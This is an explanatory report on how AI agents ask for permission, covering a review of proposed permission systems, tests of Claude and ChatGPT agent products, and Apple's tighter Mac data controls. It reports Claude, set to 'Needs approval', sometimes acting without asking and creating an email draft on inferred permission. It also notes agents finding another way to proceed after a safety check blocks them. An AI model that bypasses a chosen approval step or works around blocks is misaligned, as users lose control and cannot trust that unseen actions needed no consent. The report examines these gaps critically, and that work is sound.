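In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, before Meta launched Muse. The proposed systems were often designed to reduce the number of decisions users had to make. Six let users write rules in ordinary language, and several predicted what a user would permit. But only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

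The commercial products were better at letting users change their minds, but they tended either to ask frequently or to have an AI reviewer approve actions with little explanation. The Claude chatbot offered the options "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action without asking. In one test it created an email draft, and when Michael and Roesner asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request.

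The inference was reasonable, and a draft discloses nothing to the recipient until someone sends it. But a user who selects "Needs approval" would expect to be asked, and she could not turn off the automatic review without blocking the tool or losing access to it. If she saw no prompts, she might assume the agent had done nothing that needed her approval.

Users also could not fully withdraw their permission. In Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a computer, a user could not revoke a folder permission within a session. A new session started without the permission, but a reopened session still had it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser.

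*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a review published in May 2026, found that no product yet used "risk-adaptive" screening, which asks more often when an action is riskier. Anthropic's automatic check has since moved in that direction. In Claude Code, it blocks risky actions, and the agent then finds another way to proceed or asks the user. It also checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination, because an upload that is routine for one destination can be a leak at another. In late October 2026, Anthropic was preparing to make automatic review the default in most Claude apps. Anthropic's published tests concerned code, so they don't show whether the check would stop a message about a clinic visit.

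### Apple's controls on access to Mac data

Operating systems can also require a new decision from the user, whatever an agent's developer prefers. On 2 October 2026, Apple announced stricter controls on Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that gives an app access to most of the user's data. Apple intended the setting for software such as backup programs. Grantham-Philips quotes Apple's warning that the risks of this access "will grow substantially" as agents become more capable and autonomous.

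Apple said that users would be able to grant the access only "with very explicit user action", according to Bloomberg's *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents* (2026). Apple was concerned that some developers' use of the setting put users' messages, emails, files and web history at risk, and that these users did not fully understand what they had allowed. Apple also mentioned the privacy of the people with whom users communicate, according to Pogorelec's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026). A more explicit action may make a user's consent better informed, but it does not obtain consent from the people she communicates with.

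A test version of macOS 27.3 followed in November. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system encourages users to limit an app to the folders or other apps it needs. Users can require an app to ask each time, and a menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another. Some testers soon complained that they could not dismiss the indicator, even for apps they had already approved.

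These controls mostly govern what an agent can access, so an agent limited to the user's calendar and email could still answer her employer's question about Tuesday. The new controls also apply only to new requests. If a user gave an agent full access before the update, the agent keeps that access and macOS does not ask her again.
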